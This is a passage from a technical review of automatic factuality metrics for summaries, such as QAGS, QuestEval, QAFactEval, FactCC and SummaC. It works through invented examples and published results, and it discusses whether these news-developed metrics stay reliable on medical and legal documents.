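# Automatic Factuality Metrics for Summaries and Their Reliability Outside News

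## What these metrics measure and how they are tested

An automatic factuality metric is a program that scores how well a document, called the source, supports a summary of it. A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, when the source supports everything it states. Researchers have developed most of these metrics on news articles, starting in about 2019. Some metrics generate questions from the summary and compare the answers found in the summary and the source (QAGS, QuestEval). Others test whether the source implies the summary (SummaC), and the newest prompt a general language model such as ChatGPT to rate the summary.

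The need for factuality metrics grew as summarisation shifted from extractive to abstractive systems. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, which leaves each statement intact. Abstractive systems, including today's language models, write new sentences, which can be wrong. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) describes a news story about a teacher who tackled a student gunman. In the machine's summary, the teacher opened fire. The sentence reads well, so a reader can only find the error by comparing it with the article. Such comparisons are slow to do by hand, and Lin, in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation for one large summarisation contest would take over 3,000 hours.

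An invented pair of texts, small enough to score by hand, will show how the metrics work:

> Source: The council approved the budget on Tuesday. It cuts library funding by 12 percent. The mayor, Ana Ruiz, opposed the cut.
>
> Summary: The council approved a budget that cuts library funding by 20 percent. Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed it.

The first sentence of the summary has the wrong percentage. The second counts as faithful, though a strict reader could object that Ruiz opposed the cut and that "it" might mean the whole budget. Human labellers disagree over cases like that.

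### Why word overlap is not enough

The older standard measure, ROUGE, never looks at the source. It compares the machine's summary with a reference summary that a person has written, by counting shared n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words):

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{reference n-grams that also occur in the summary}}{\text{all n-grams in the reference}}$$

Suppose the reference for the council story is the summary above with the right figure, 12 percent. The faulty summary matches 16 of the reference's 17 words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.94. A faithful rewording, "Councillors voted for a spending plan that takes 12 percent from libraries. Ruiz objected," matches five and gets 0.29.

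Lin's paper contains a similar case. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" receive the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one pair of adjacent words with it. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, and it scores the two sentences 0.75 and 0.5. The wrong number in the library cut example barely lowers ROUGE-L, however, because 16 of the 17 words are still in order.

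Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, attribute this problem to two properties of such measures. They weight all n-grams equally, so a wrongly added "not" barely changes the score of an otherwise matching sentence. They also need a reference summary, and usually have only one, although any document has many acceptable summaries. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, describe a news story about people-smuggling for which "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a good summary but would score zero. In medicine, *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) compared five versions of a system that summarises clinical trials. The versions had similar ROUGE scores, but the number of summaries that a doctor rated as at least moderately accurate ranged from 34 to 54 out of 100.

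Factuality metrics compare the summary directly with the source, without using a reference summary. This means they can also be used on a hospital record that nobody has summarised.

### Faithful, true, and two kinds of error

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss an article about the London mayoral race that never mentions the year. A summary that dates the election to 2016 is correct but unfaithful to the article. A summary can also be faithful and wrong, for example if it copies a mistaken dose from a patient's record. Despite their name, most factuality metrics test only for faithfulness.

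Maynez and colleagues also sorted errors by where they come from. An intrinsic error misrepresents something in the source, such as changing 12 percent to 20. An extrinsic error adds something the source does not contain. For example, "Mayor Ana Ruiz, a former librarian, opposed it" contains an extrinsic error if the source doesn't mention that job, even if Ruiz did work as a librarian. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) splits extrinsic errors further into true, false and outdated additions. An outdated addition might name a former president as the current one.

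Researchers disagree about whether an addition that is true but not supported by the source should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues thought it should not, because human writers also draw on background knowledge. But over 90 percent of the extrinsic additions in their sample of summaries were false, and *SummaC* (2021) cited the inaccuracy of such additions as its reason for labelling both kinds of error "inconsistent". *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of metrics across eleven labelled datasets, applied a strict rule that counts even true additions as errors, because support in a given text is better defined than truth in the world, which depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that checking against the source alone penalises human writers more, because people more often add outside facts deliberately, as context, while language models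 more often fabricate them. For a hospital record, the strict rule still seems safer, because a reader who assumes that a diagnosis came from the chart is misled even if the diagnosis later proves correct.

A summary can be faithful to its source and still leave out important information. One that omits a patient's penicillin allergy, for example, can get a perfect faithfulness score. Maynez and colleagues warned that metrics that don't use a reference summary are easy to game, because the first sentence of any document is a perfectly faithful summary of it.

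### Comparing scores with human labels

Researchers test a metric by having people label machine-written summaries for faithfulness, running the metric on the same summaries, and comparing its output with the labels. This is called meta-evaluation.

Datasets label summaries in different ways. Wang and colleagues showed paid online workers one summary sentence at a time next to the full article and asked for a yes or no. Three workers judged each summary, the majority decided each sentence, and the summary's label was the average over its sentences. The council summary, with one bad sentence and one good one, would get 0.5. In *TRUE* it would get 0, because a single bad sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Other datasets use ratings from 1 to 5, which then have to be converted to a yes or no. *TRUE* and *SummaC* both did this for the SummEval dataset, and both counted a summary as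 faithful only if every rater gave it a 5. Yet *TRUE* lists 81.6 percent of the SummEval summaries as faithful and *SummaC* lists 90.6 percent, on slightly different numbers of summaries. Small choices in preparing the data can evidently change the labels.

When labels and scores are both graded, the usual comparison is a correlation, which runs from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1. For human labels $x_i$ and metric scores $y_i$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, Pearson's correlation is

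$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation reaches 1 only if the scores rise in a straight line with the labels. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order matters. If people label three summaries 0, 0.5 and 1 and a metric scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.92. Neither is defined when every summary has the same label, because the formula would then divide by zero.

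It also matters whether the correlation is computed across systems or across individual summaries. Lin tested ROUGE by comparing each system's average score with its average human rating. A metric can rank systems correctly and still be wrong about many individual summaries, because errors cancel in an average. *TRUE* objects to system-level correlations for this reason. A doctor reading one summary needs a metric that is reliable on individual summaries.

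Accuracy, the share of summaries that a metric classifies correctly, is a badly misleading measure of yes-or-no verdicts when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 summaries are unfaithful, a program that labels every summary "faithful" is 95 percent accurate but catches none of the unfaithful ones. A second program that catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 19 of the 95 faithful summaries is only 80 percent accurate, although it is plainly more useful.

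Balanced accuracy repairs this by computing the share of correct verdicts separately for each group and averaging the two:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful summaries passed}}{\text{all faithful}} + \frac{\text{unfaithful summaries flagged}}{\text{all unfaithful}}\right)$$

The first program now gets (100 + 0)/2 = 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, and the second gets 80 percent. *SummaC* adopted this measure because the share of faithful summaries in its six datasets ranged from 6.6 to 90.6 percent. More recently, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) used it to test its language-model fact checkers.

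However, balanced accuracy also has a weakness, which is that it doesn't show what share of a program's flags are false alarms. The second program scored 80 percent even though 19 of its 23 flags were false alarms. Someone who had to follow up each flag might give up.

Most metrics return a number, so a yes-or-no verdict requires a threshold. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) distinguishes between choosing a separate threshold for each dataset and using a single one for all. Separate thresholds make a metric look better, but they require labelled examples of the kind of text being checked, which a hospital may not have.

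The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids the need to choose a threshold. The curve plots the share of faithful summaries that the metric correctly accepts against the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts, at every possible threshold. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) explains the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. If two faithful summaries score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfaithful ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the faithful summary scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

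Opitz objects that nobody can use a metric without a threshold. If every faithful summary of hospital notes scored 0.4 and every unfaithful one 0.3, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 carried over from news would reject them all. Rare errors are also a problem. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that when one class is very scarce, many false alarms can still amount to a low false-alarm rate, and therefore a misleadingly high AUC.

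### The news collections and what lies outside them

Most of the human labels belong to summaries of articles from two collections. CNN/Daily Mail has about 312,000 online news articles, each with a few highlights written by editors. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built it to force systems to rephrase, and measured how it differs from the two halves of the older collection:

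| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Summary words not in the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Summary word pairs not in the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |

Systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail copy a lot from the source articles. See and colleagues found that their model reproduced whole article sentences 35 percent of the time, while the editors' highlights did so 1.3 percent of the time.

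Each summary in XSum is the article's opening sentence, which Narayan and colleagues removed from the text. Facts that appear only in that sentence, such as a person's first name, are therefore missing from the source, which affects labels based on the dataset. Maynez and colleagues had three people check 500 of these sentences, and in 76.9 percent of them all three marked some of the same wording as unsupported. A system trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported information. Wang and colleagues put the opening sentence back into the article before collecting labels.

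Medical and legal documents are often much longer than news articles. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) includes a set of government reports that average 27,631 words, about 64 times the length of an XSum article. When Ramprasad and colleagues kept only the test documents under 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 22,000 news articles and 3,000 US bills remained, but only 200 medical papers. The vocabulary is also specialised and full of abbreviations, some of them ambiguous. For example, "MS" in a patient's notes can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Much of the meaning depends on numbers like doses, dates and section references, where one wrong digit can change the meaning completely.

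The location of the evidence also varies by type of document. News stories put the main facts first, and in a sample of CNN/Daily Mail articles, Kryściński and colleagues found nearly 60 percent of the important information in the first third. They noted that legal documents have no such layout. A definition on page 2 of a contract can change the meaning of a clause on page 40, and one sentence about a patient's kidneys may depend on a week of blood tests.

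*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) lists generality across domains among five conditions that a factuality metric must meet. In 2024, Ramprasad and colleagues observed that researchers had tested existing metrics almost exclusively on news. Do these metrics agree with human judgments as closely in medicine and law as they do on short news articles?

If a metric's agreement with human judgments drops outside news, the cause matters as much as the size of the drop. The metric may handle unfamiliar vocabulary or long texts poorly, which better training or a better search for the relevant passages might fix. A sound metric could also look unreliable because the test contains few errors or has faulty labels. Copying is harder to classify as a problem with the metric or with the test. A sentence copied unchanged from the source is nearly always faithful, so a metric that did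 little more than detect copying could agree well with people on some collections and fail where errors occur in text that looks copied.

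## Metrics that ask and answer questions: QAGS, QuestEval and QAFactEval

Question-answering metrics are based on the idea that a question about a faithful summary should get the same answer from the source as from the summary. QAGS, QuestEval and QAFactEval differ in how they generate the questions, find the answers and compare them.

### QAGS step by step

Wang and colleagues define the consistency of a summary $Y$ with a source $X$ as an average over the questions $Q$ that one could ask about the summary:

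$$E_{Q \sim p(Q|Y)}\big[D\big(p(A|Q,X),\; p(A|Q,Y)\big)\big]$$

The two inner terms are the likely answers $A$ given the source and given the summary, and $D$ measures how similar they are. No program can go through every possible question, so QAGS makes do with 20:

1. A language-processing tool picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary to serve as answers.
2. A question writer produces ten candidate questions for each answer. It is a copy of the language model BART, fine-tuned on NewsQA, a collection of questions about CNN articles.
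3. A filter removes duplicates, questions of fewer than three tokens, and questions for which the answering model finds no answer. The 20 most probable questions remain.
4. The answering model picks a phrase from the source and a phrase from the summary as its two answers to each question, or returns "no answer". It is a copy of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of them unanswerable.
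5. A formula called token F1 compares the two answers to each question, and the average over all questions is the QAGS score.

If one answer has $a$ tokens, the other has $b$, and they share $m$, then

$$F1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Three questions are enough to score the council summary from the previous section:

| Question | Answer in summary | Answer in source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the budget? | the council | the council | 1 |
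| By how much does it cut library funding? | 20 percent | 12 percent | 0.5 |
| Who is the mayor? | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz | 1 |

The average is 0.83, although the most important figure in the summary is wrong. The wrong answer scores 0.5 because it shares the word "percent" with the right one. With more questions, the error would be even harder to detect from the average, since nine correct answers and this one would give 0.95. Counting only identical answers as correct would lower the score in the table to 0.67. Wang and colleagues tried this stricter rule and found that it reduced agreement with human labels on CNN/Daily Mail and barely changed it on XSum.

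With token F1, QAGS reached a Pearson correlation with human labels of 54.5 on CNN/Daily Mail and 17.5 on XSum (these papers multiply correlations by 100). The best word-overlap measures reached 29.7 and 13.2. With 10 questions instead of 20, the QAGS correlation on CNN/Daily Mail fell to 41.2.

Wang and colleagues also manually checked 400 questions about XSum summaries, along with their answers. Fewer than 9 percent of the questions were nonsensical. The answering model was wrong about the summary in only 1.75 percent of cases but wrong about the article in 32.5 percent, evidently because an answer is much harder to find in a few hundred words than in one sentence. In another 8 percent of cases, both answers were right, but F1 missed the match because the wording differed. For a question about where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, the answer from the article was "six separate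 catacombs" and the answer from the summary was "ancient Egypt", which share no words.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) introduced a nearly identical metric in the same year. FEQA takes the phrase chosen in step 1 as the summary's answer, so the answering model runs only on the source. Its question-generating model was trained on QA2D, a dataset that pairs statements with questions, such as "Sally was born in 1958" with "When was Sally born?". Because this conversion is almost mechanical, Durmus and colleagues expected it to work on many kinds of text. They tested FEQA on single sentences, excluding those copied whole from the article, and found correlations of 32.0 on CNN/Daily Mail and 26.3 on XSum. The other measures they tried reached at most 13.3 on CNN/Daily Mail, and none had a significant correlation on XSum.

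These results did not hold on every dataset. Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, ran FEQA on SummEval, another set of labelled news summaries, and got a correlation of 20, compared with 25 for ROUGE-2. They caution that people labelled the two datasets differently, so the comparison may not be fair. Still, the result suggests that how well a metric does can depend heavily on the test set, even within news.

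### QuestEval and the cost of measuring two things

QAGS and FEQA generate questions only from the summary. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary, to measure whether the summary covers the important points. The questions from the summary give a precision score, and those from the source give a recall score.

Let $n$ be the number of questions written from the summary. For question $i$, let $r_i$ be the expected answer and $s_i$ the answer found in the source. Precision is the average F1 between the two answers:

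$$\text{Prec} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F1(s_i, r_i)$$

Recall uses $k$ questions written from the source:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,(1 - u_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $u_j$ is the probability that the answering model assigns to "unanswerable" when given question $j$ and the summary. So $1 - u_j$ is the probability, according to the model, that the summary contains an answer. Scialom and colleagues call this answerability. They use it for recall because F1 is zero for a pair like "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", which name the same thing. The drawback is that a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. They accept this for recall but keep F1 for precision, which is meant to penalize wrong answers.

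The factor $w_j$ is the weight of question $j$. To learn the weights, Scialom and colleagues wrote questions from news articles and labelled each one important if the human-written summary of the article contained an answer. A classifier trained on these labels then estimates the probability that a new question is important. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

$$\text{QuestEval} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Prec} \cdot \text{Rec}}{\text{Prec} + \text{Rec}}$$

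Suppose the council article produces questions about when the council approved the budget, how large the library cut is, and who the mayor is, and the classifier gives them weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The faulty summary omits the day but answers the other two questions, and the wrong percentage gets full credit, so its recall is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. Combined with the precision of 0.83, this gives a QuestEval score of 0.86. A summary that only repeats the article's first sentence, "The council approved the budget on Tuesday," has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. Its final score is 0.20, far below that of the faulty summary, even though it contains no errors.

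The same problem shows up in the results that Scialom and colleagues report. The table gives Pearson correlations (× 100) with human ratings of consistency:

| Metric | SummEval | QAGS-XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| QuestEval, learned weights | 42.0 | 29.0 |
| QuestEval, equal weights | 43.7 | 30.4 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 30.5 | 13.9 |

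On both datasets, precision alone agrees with human judgments of faithfulness better than the full metric does, and the learned weights slightly reduce agreement. The full metric agrees better with human judgments of relevance, meaning whether the summary picks the important content. It scores 39.2 for relevance on SummEval, against 22.2 for precision alone. Precision without the recall half is therefore the better choice for someone who cares only about faithfulness.

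The gap between QAGS and QuestEval's precision is harder to explain because the two formulas are nearly the same. Most of it presumably comes from the models. Scialom and colleagues used a newer language model, T5, and trained it on both SQuAD and NewsQA. They also created extra unanswerable questions by pairing questions with the wrong passages, but that made only a small difference. The released program may also differ from the published formula. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) describes the program's answer comparison as an average of word overlap, answerability and BERTScore, which compares words by their numerical representations in a language model. Two studies that report a "QuestEval" score may therefore have computed it differently.

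### What QAFactEval changed

By 2021, several question-answering metrics had similar structures but different components, and it was unclear which components mattered. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this by starting with the best combination found, replacing one component at a time, and measuring balanced accuracy on validation data from the six *SummaC* datasets. The full combination scored 77.5.

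| Step | QAFactEval's choice | Replacement | Score with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers | Noun phrases | Names only | 66.4 |
| Writing questions | BART trained on QA2D | T5 trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Answering | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7 |
| Comparing answers | LERC | Token F1 | 71.7 |
| Handling unanswerable questions | Filter and penalty | Neither | 67.4 |

Using only names as answers works badly because a summary contains about three on average, compared with more than ten noun phrases. The best question generator produces long, clumsy questions of about 17 tokens that reuse most of the summary's wording. More fluent questions did worse. One example in the paper is "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", which is awkward but which the answering model could handle. The choice of answering model made little difference.

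QAFactEval treats unanswerable questions in two ways. If the answering model can't answer a question from the summary used to generate it, the question is probably defective, and the filter removes it. If the model can answer it from the summary but not from the source, the answer scores zero. Without this penalty, the model would have to return its best guess, which may be a phrase that occurs in both texts in different contexts, so an intrinsic error could be scored as a match.

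LERC, the new comparison step, is a model trained on 40,000 human judgments of whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. In an example from Deutsch and Roth, the people who arrived are "emergency responders" in the source and "paramedics" in another text. Token F1 scores the pair 0, while LERC scores it 0.62.

However, Deutsch and Roth also found that LERC did not improve FEQA. They labelled 200 pairs of FEQA's answers by hand, and token F1 classified 91 percent of them correctly, statistically no different from LERC's 88.5 percent. They attribute this to news summarisers copying so much from the article that the two answers usually have the same words. The results in *QAFactEval* suggest that the version of LERC Deutsch and Roth used was also a reason. That original version scored 71.8, practically the same as F1, and the score improved only when Fabbri and colleagues rebuilt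 LERC on stronger language models.

On the test data, QAFactEval reached a balanced accuracy of 77.8, compared with 68.2 for QuestEval and 75.7 for the best entailment model tested. The 14 percent improvement over QuestEval reported in the paper is relative, and the absolute gain is 9.6 points. QAFactEval also had higher correlations with human labels than QuestEval on five of six collections. The exception was a set of XSum summaries in which people had marked individual wrong words, where QuestEval scored 45 and QAFactEval 29.

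All of these summaries were of CNN/Daily Mail or XSum articles. Fabbri and colleagues chose the components because they worked on news, and others might have worked better on contracts or hospital notes. For instance, long questions that repeat the summary's wording are easiest to answer when the source uses that wording too.

### Why a wrong answer does not point to the error

Unlike a single score, question-answering metrics seem to offer a list of the questions that failed, which should show where the summary is wrong. Wang and colleagues presented this as a strength of QAGS. A lawyer checking a summary of a 40-page contract would find such a list very useful.

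Kamoi and colleagues tested it and found that it doesn't work. They used news summaries in which people had marked the wrong words, and checked whether QuestEval and QAFactEval gave low scores to the names and noun phrases containing them. As a baseline they used a trivial rule that calls a content word wrong if it does not occur in the article. The table gives F1 scores for finding the wrong phrases (here F1 combines the share of flagged phrases that are wrong with the share of wrong phrases that the metric flags). It includes only phrases that both metrics evaluated:

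| Method | XSum (first set) | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-in-article rule | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The trivial rule beat both metrics on every dataset. Both metrics had judged whole summaries better than the rule did on the first XSum set, so their poor result here doesn't show that they are generally weak.

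The main cause is that questions repeat errors from the summary. In the council example, a long question with the answer "the council" might be "Who approved a budget that cuts library funding by 20 percent?" The source mentions no such budget, so a good answering model returns "no answer", and "the council" gets a score of zero although it is correct. On CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval accepted 92.8 percent of the correct phrases when the question contained no error from the summary, but only 65.4 percent when the question repeated an invented detail.

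This does not make the score for the whole summary less accurate, and may even make it more accurate. Only unfaithful summaries can pass errors on to their questions, and those errors lower the summaries' scores further by causing correct phrases to fail.

Shorter questions inherit fewer errors from the summary, but they can be too vague. If a summary says that heavy rain fell in Cambridgeshire, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary and perhaps several in the article. Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand, in short, medium and long versions, to see whether better questions would solve the problem. None of the three lengths beat QAFactEval's own questions. Picking the best question for each phrase afterwards did help, but that requires already knowing which phrases are wrong. They concluded that designers should prefer entailment, since a question that contains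 nearly the whole sentence is a roundabout way of testing whether the source implies that sentence.

These metrics can miss errors outside names and noun phrases because they don't generate questions about them. About 26 percent of the wrong words in these datasets were of this kind, mostly prepositions, verbs and auxiliaries. QAFactEval's filter also discards around 30 percent of the phrases it could have checked, compared with under 5 percent for QuestEval, which generates several questions per phrase. In law and medicine, a verb or auxiliary can be critical. Replacing "may terminate" with "shall terminate" turns a right into a duty without changing a noun. If a summary says that a doctor stopped warfarin when the record says the doctor started it, the question "What did the doctor stop?" might still produce the answer "warfarin" from the record and receive a perfect score.

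### Which parts depend on news

The training data for the question and answer models is the most obvious link to news, though it may not be the most serious. Wang and colleagues tested it by retraining the QAGS question writer on Wikipedia questions from SQuAD instead of CNN questions from NewsQA. The correlation fell slightly, from 54.5 to 51.5 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 17.5 to 15.3 on XSum. But the change in training data was also small, because Wikipedia and CNN both publish edited prose in full sentences for general readers, unlike a nurse's shorthand or an indemnity clause. The articles being summarized were still news, so the test shows little about answering questions from unfamiliar documents, the step that failed most often.

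Length probably adds to the difficulty, since Durmus and colleagues noticed that the answering model made more mistakes on long articles.

QuestEval's question weights depend more clearly on news, since they reflect what CNN and Daily Mail editors considered worth including. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that importance depends on the reader. For example, a buyer and a seller may want different things from a summary of the same contract. They designed the weights to be replaceable, but new ones would require human-written summaries from the new field. Using only QuestEval's precision score avoids this problem.

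The comparison of answers may be the most fragile step. In an invented example, a nurse's note reads "afebrile overnight", and the summary says that the patient had no fever overnight. "Afebrile" and "no fever" mean the same thing but have no token in common, so their F1 is 0, and the metric treats a correct statement as an error. If the note had said "fever overnight", the answers "fever" and "no fever" would share one token and score 2 × 1/(1 + 2), or 0.67. The contradiction thus scores higher than the synonym. This matters less on news because summarisers tend to reuse the article's words, whereas a summary that translates clinical terms for patients replaces the words that the comparison relies on.

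A learned comparison like LERC might recognise the synonym, but its training data came from general reading-comprehension questions. You and Guo (2025) raise this concern in *PlainQAFact*, which adapts QAFactEval to plain-language summaries of medical research. They replaced LERC with BERTScore, used the language model Llama 3.1 to choose the answers, and added a search of medical textbooks and a clinical reference work for statements that go beyond the source. Swapping LERC back in made no significant difference, and on their main dataset, where a language model had inserted the errors, the unmodified QAFactEval did as well overall as their version. The added search also changes what the metric measures, because a statement that is true in medicine but missing from the source can now get a high score, whereas a strict test of faithfulness would reject it.

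Newer versions use a general language model to write and answer the questions. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts one to write four to ten questions per summary, including "how" and "why" questions, so the answers no longer have to be names or nouns. Any answer pair with a similarity of 0.6 or less scores zero. With word overlap as the similarity measure, "20 percent" against "12 percent" would lose its half mark, and the council summary would drop from 0.83 to 0.67. Nguyen and colleagues also tried comparing answers by embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), which should handle synonyms better, but word overlap was steadier across their datasets and correlated twice as strongly with human labels on SummEval. The version using the better of their two language models beat QuestEval on SummEval, but neither model's version correlated significantly with human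 consistency labels on long government reports.

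## Metrics that test entailment: SummaC and the trained checkers

An entailment model takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). With the council article as the premise, the intrinsic error "20 percent" should count as a contradiction, and the extrinsic claim that the mayor used to be a librarian should count as neutral. Either one makes the summary unfaithful, so most metrics use the probability of entailment as their score.

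Unlike a question-answering metric, an entailment test checks the whole sentence, including its verbs, and doesn't require writing questions or matching answers. The main difficulty is the length of the source document, because entailment models usually learn from pairs of single sentences and even a news article has about 30 sentences.

### Why sentence-trained models did poorly on news

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested a BERT model trained on MNLI, a standard collection of entailment pairs, using a whole news article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5 percent, barely better than chance. The test may have been a little unfair, because they had removed the neutral examples from the training data, which left no claims that the premise neither supports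 nor contradicts. *SummaC* later reported a still poor 61.3 percent on the same test summaries, with a newer model and a tuned threshold.

*SummaC* also gives an example of this failure, in which a four-sentence source does not support the last sentence of a three-sentence summary. The entailment model scores that sentence at most 0.04 against each source sentence separately, but it scores the whole summary 0.91 against the whole source. A likely reason is that entailment models rely on word overlap, and a longer premise contains more of the summary's words.

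Comparing one sentence at a time did not solve the problem by itself, however. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had already used sentence-level scores from five entailment models to pick one of five alternative summaries for each of 200 news articles. For 107 articles, the alternatives included both correct and incorrect summaries. The summariser's top-ranked summary was incorrect for 42.1 percent of these articles. Picking by BERT's scores lowered this to 28.0 percent, but two of the other models raised it, to 45.8 and 51.4 percent. On 100 new articles, picking with a model called ESIM increased the number of incorrect summaries from 26 to 29.

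In a simpler test, Falke and colleagues paired a source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The models scored the incorrect one higher in 32 to 43 percent of 373 cases, while people chose it in 16 percent. One source sentence was about a house built for a former Australian prime minister, which had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary described the house as "built for inspection", but nearly all its words appeared in the source in nearly the same order. All five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96 percent.

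Falke and colleagues suggested two causes, reliance on word overlap and the change of domain. Some of their models were trained on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which have little in common with news. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports significantly higher accuracy on the same test after adding ANLI to the training data. ANLI is a set of entailment examples that people wrote so that existing models would misclassify them.

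### FactCC and synthetic errors

Kryściński and colleagues responded by training a model on the task itself. No large collection of labelled summaries existed, so they generated training examples automatically. Their program picks a random sentence from a CNN/Daily Mail article and labels it consistent. It creates more consistent examples by translating sentences into another language and back, which changes the wording. It creates inconsistent ones by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not". This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them inconsistent.

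The resulting checker, FactCC, is a BERT model that takes the whole article and one summary sentence as input. Kryściński and colleagues used the whole article because a summary sentence may combine several parts of it, and because a word like "it" can refer back to an earlier sentence. FactCC's balanced accuracy on 503 hand-labelled summary sentences was 74.2 percent.

FactCC is limited because it was trained only on the errors its makers thought to insert. Most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for a person to spot but hard to turn into an editing rule. Its training covered the kind of error in the council summary's "20 percent", but not the kind in a summary that says a patient took a drug they had refused.

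### SummaC step by step

SummaC returned to applying ordinary entailment models to pairs of sentences. It has two versions, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", because it needs no further training) and SummaC-Conv (for "convolution"). Both start by splitting the source into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$. The entailment model then fills an $M \times N$ matrix, where the entry $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ implies summary sentence $j$.

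SummaC-ZS takes the highest score in each column and averages these maxima:

$$\text{SummaC-ZS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i} E_{ij}$$

The maximum reflects the assumption that one supporting source sentence is enough. The scores are then averaged because every summary sentence needs support. Falke and colleagues had used the same formula two years earlier.

The matrix for the council example might look like this, with invented scores. The middle column shows what the scores would be if the summary had the right percentage.

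| Source sentence | "... by 20 percent" | "... by 12 percent" | "Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the budget on Tuesday. | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| It cuts library funding by 12 percent. | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| The mayor, Ana Ruiz, opposed the cut. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| **Maximum** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The faulty summary scores (0.05 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.48, much lower than the 0.83 it received from QAGS. The 0.05 is the score for the sentence that contains the error.

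But the corrected summary scores only (0.30 + 0.90)/2 = 0.60, even though it is entirely faithful. Its first sentence says that the council approved a budget and that this budget cuts library funding by 12 percent. The first source sentence supports only the approval, and the second supports only the cut. A reader also can't tell what "it" refers to in the second sentence without reading the first. No single pair contains all the evidence, so a good entailment model should give each pair a low score.

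Joining the first two source sentences would fix this. If the joined text implied the corrected sentence with a probability of 0.95, the corrected summary would score 0.93, while the faulty summary would stay near 0.48.

As with QAGS, averaging can hide a single error in a longer summary. One wrong dose in a ten-sentence discharge summary might lower its score only to 0.88, which is still far higher than the faithful council summary's score. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would reveal the error, but it would also flag every sentence whose evidence is spread over several source sentences.

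### What the convolution adds

A single wrong entailment score can decide a sentence's result in SummaC-ZS, since only the maximum counts. SummaC-Conv uses all the scores in a column. It sorts them into bins of equal width and counts how many fall into each. With five bins, the three columns of the council matrix become:

- [3, 0, 0, 0, 0] for "by 20 percent"
- [1, 2, 0, 0, 0] for "by 12 percent"
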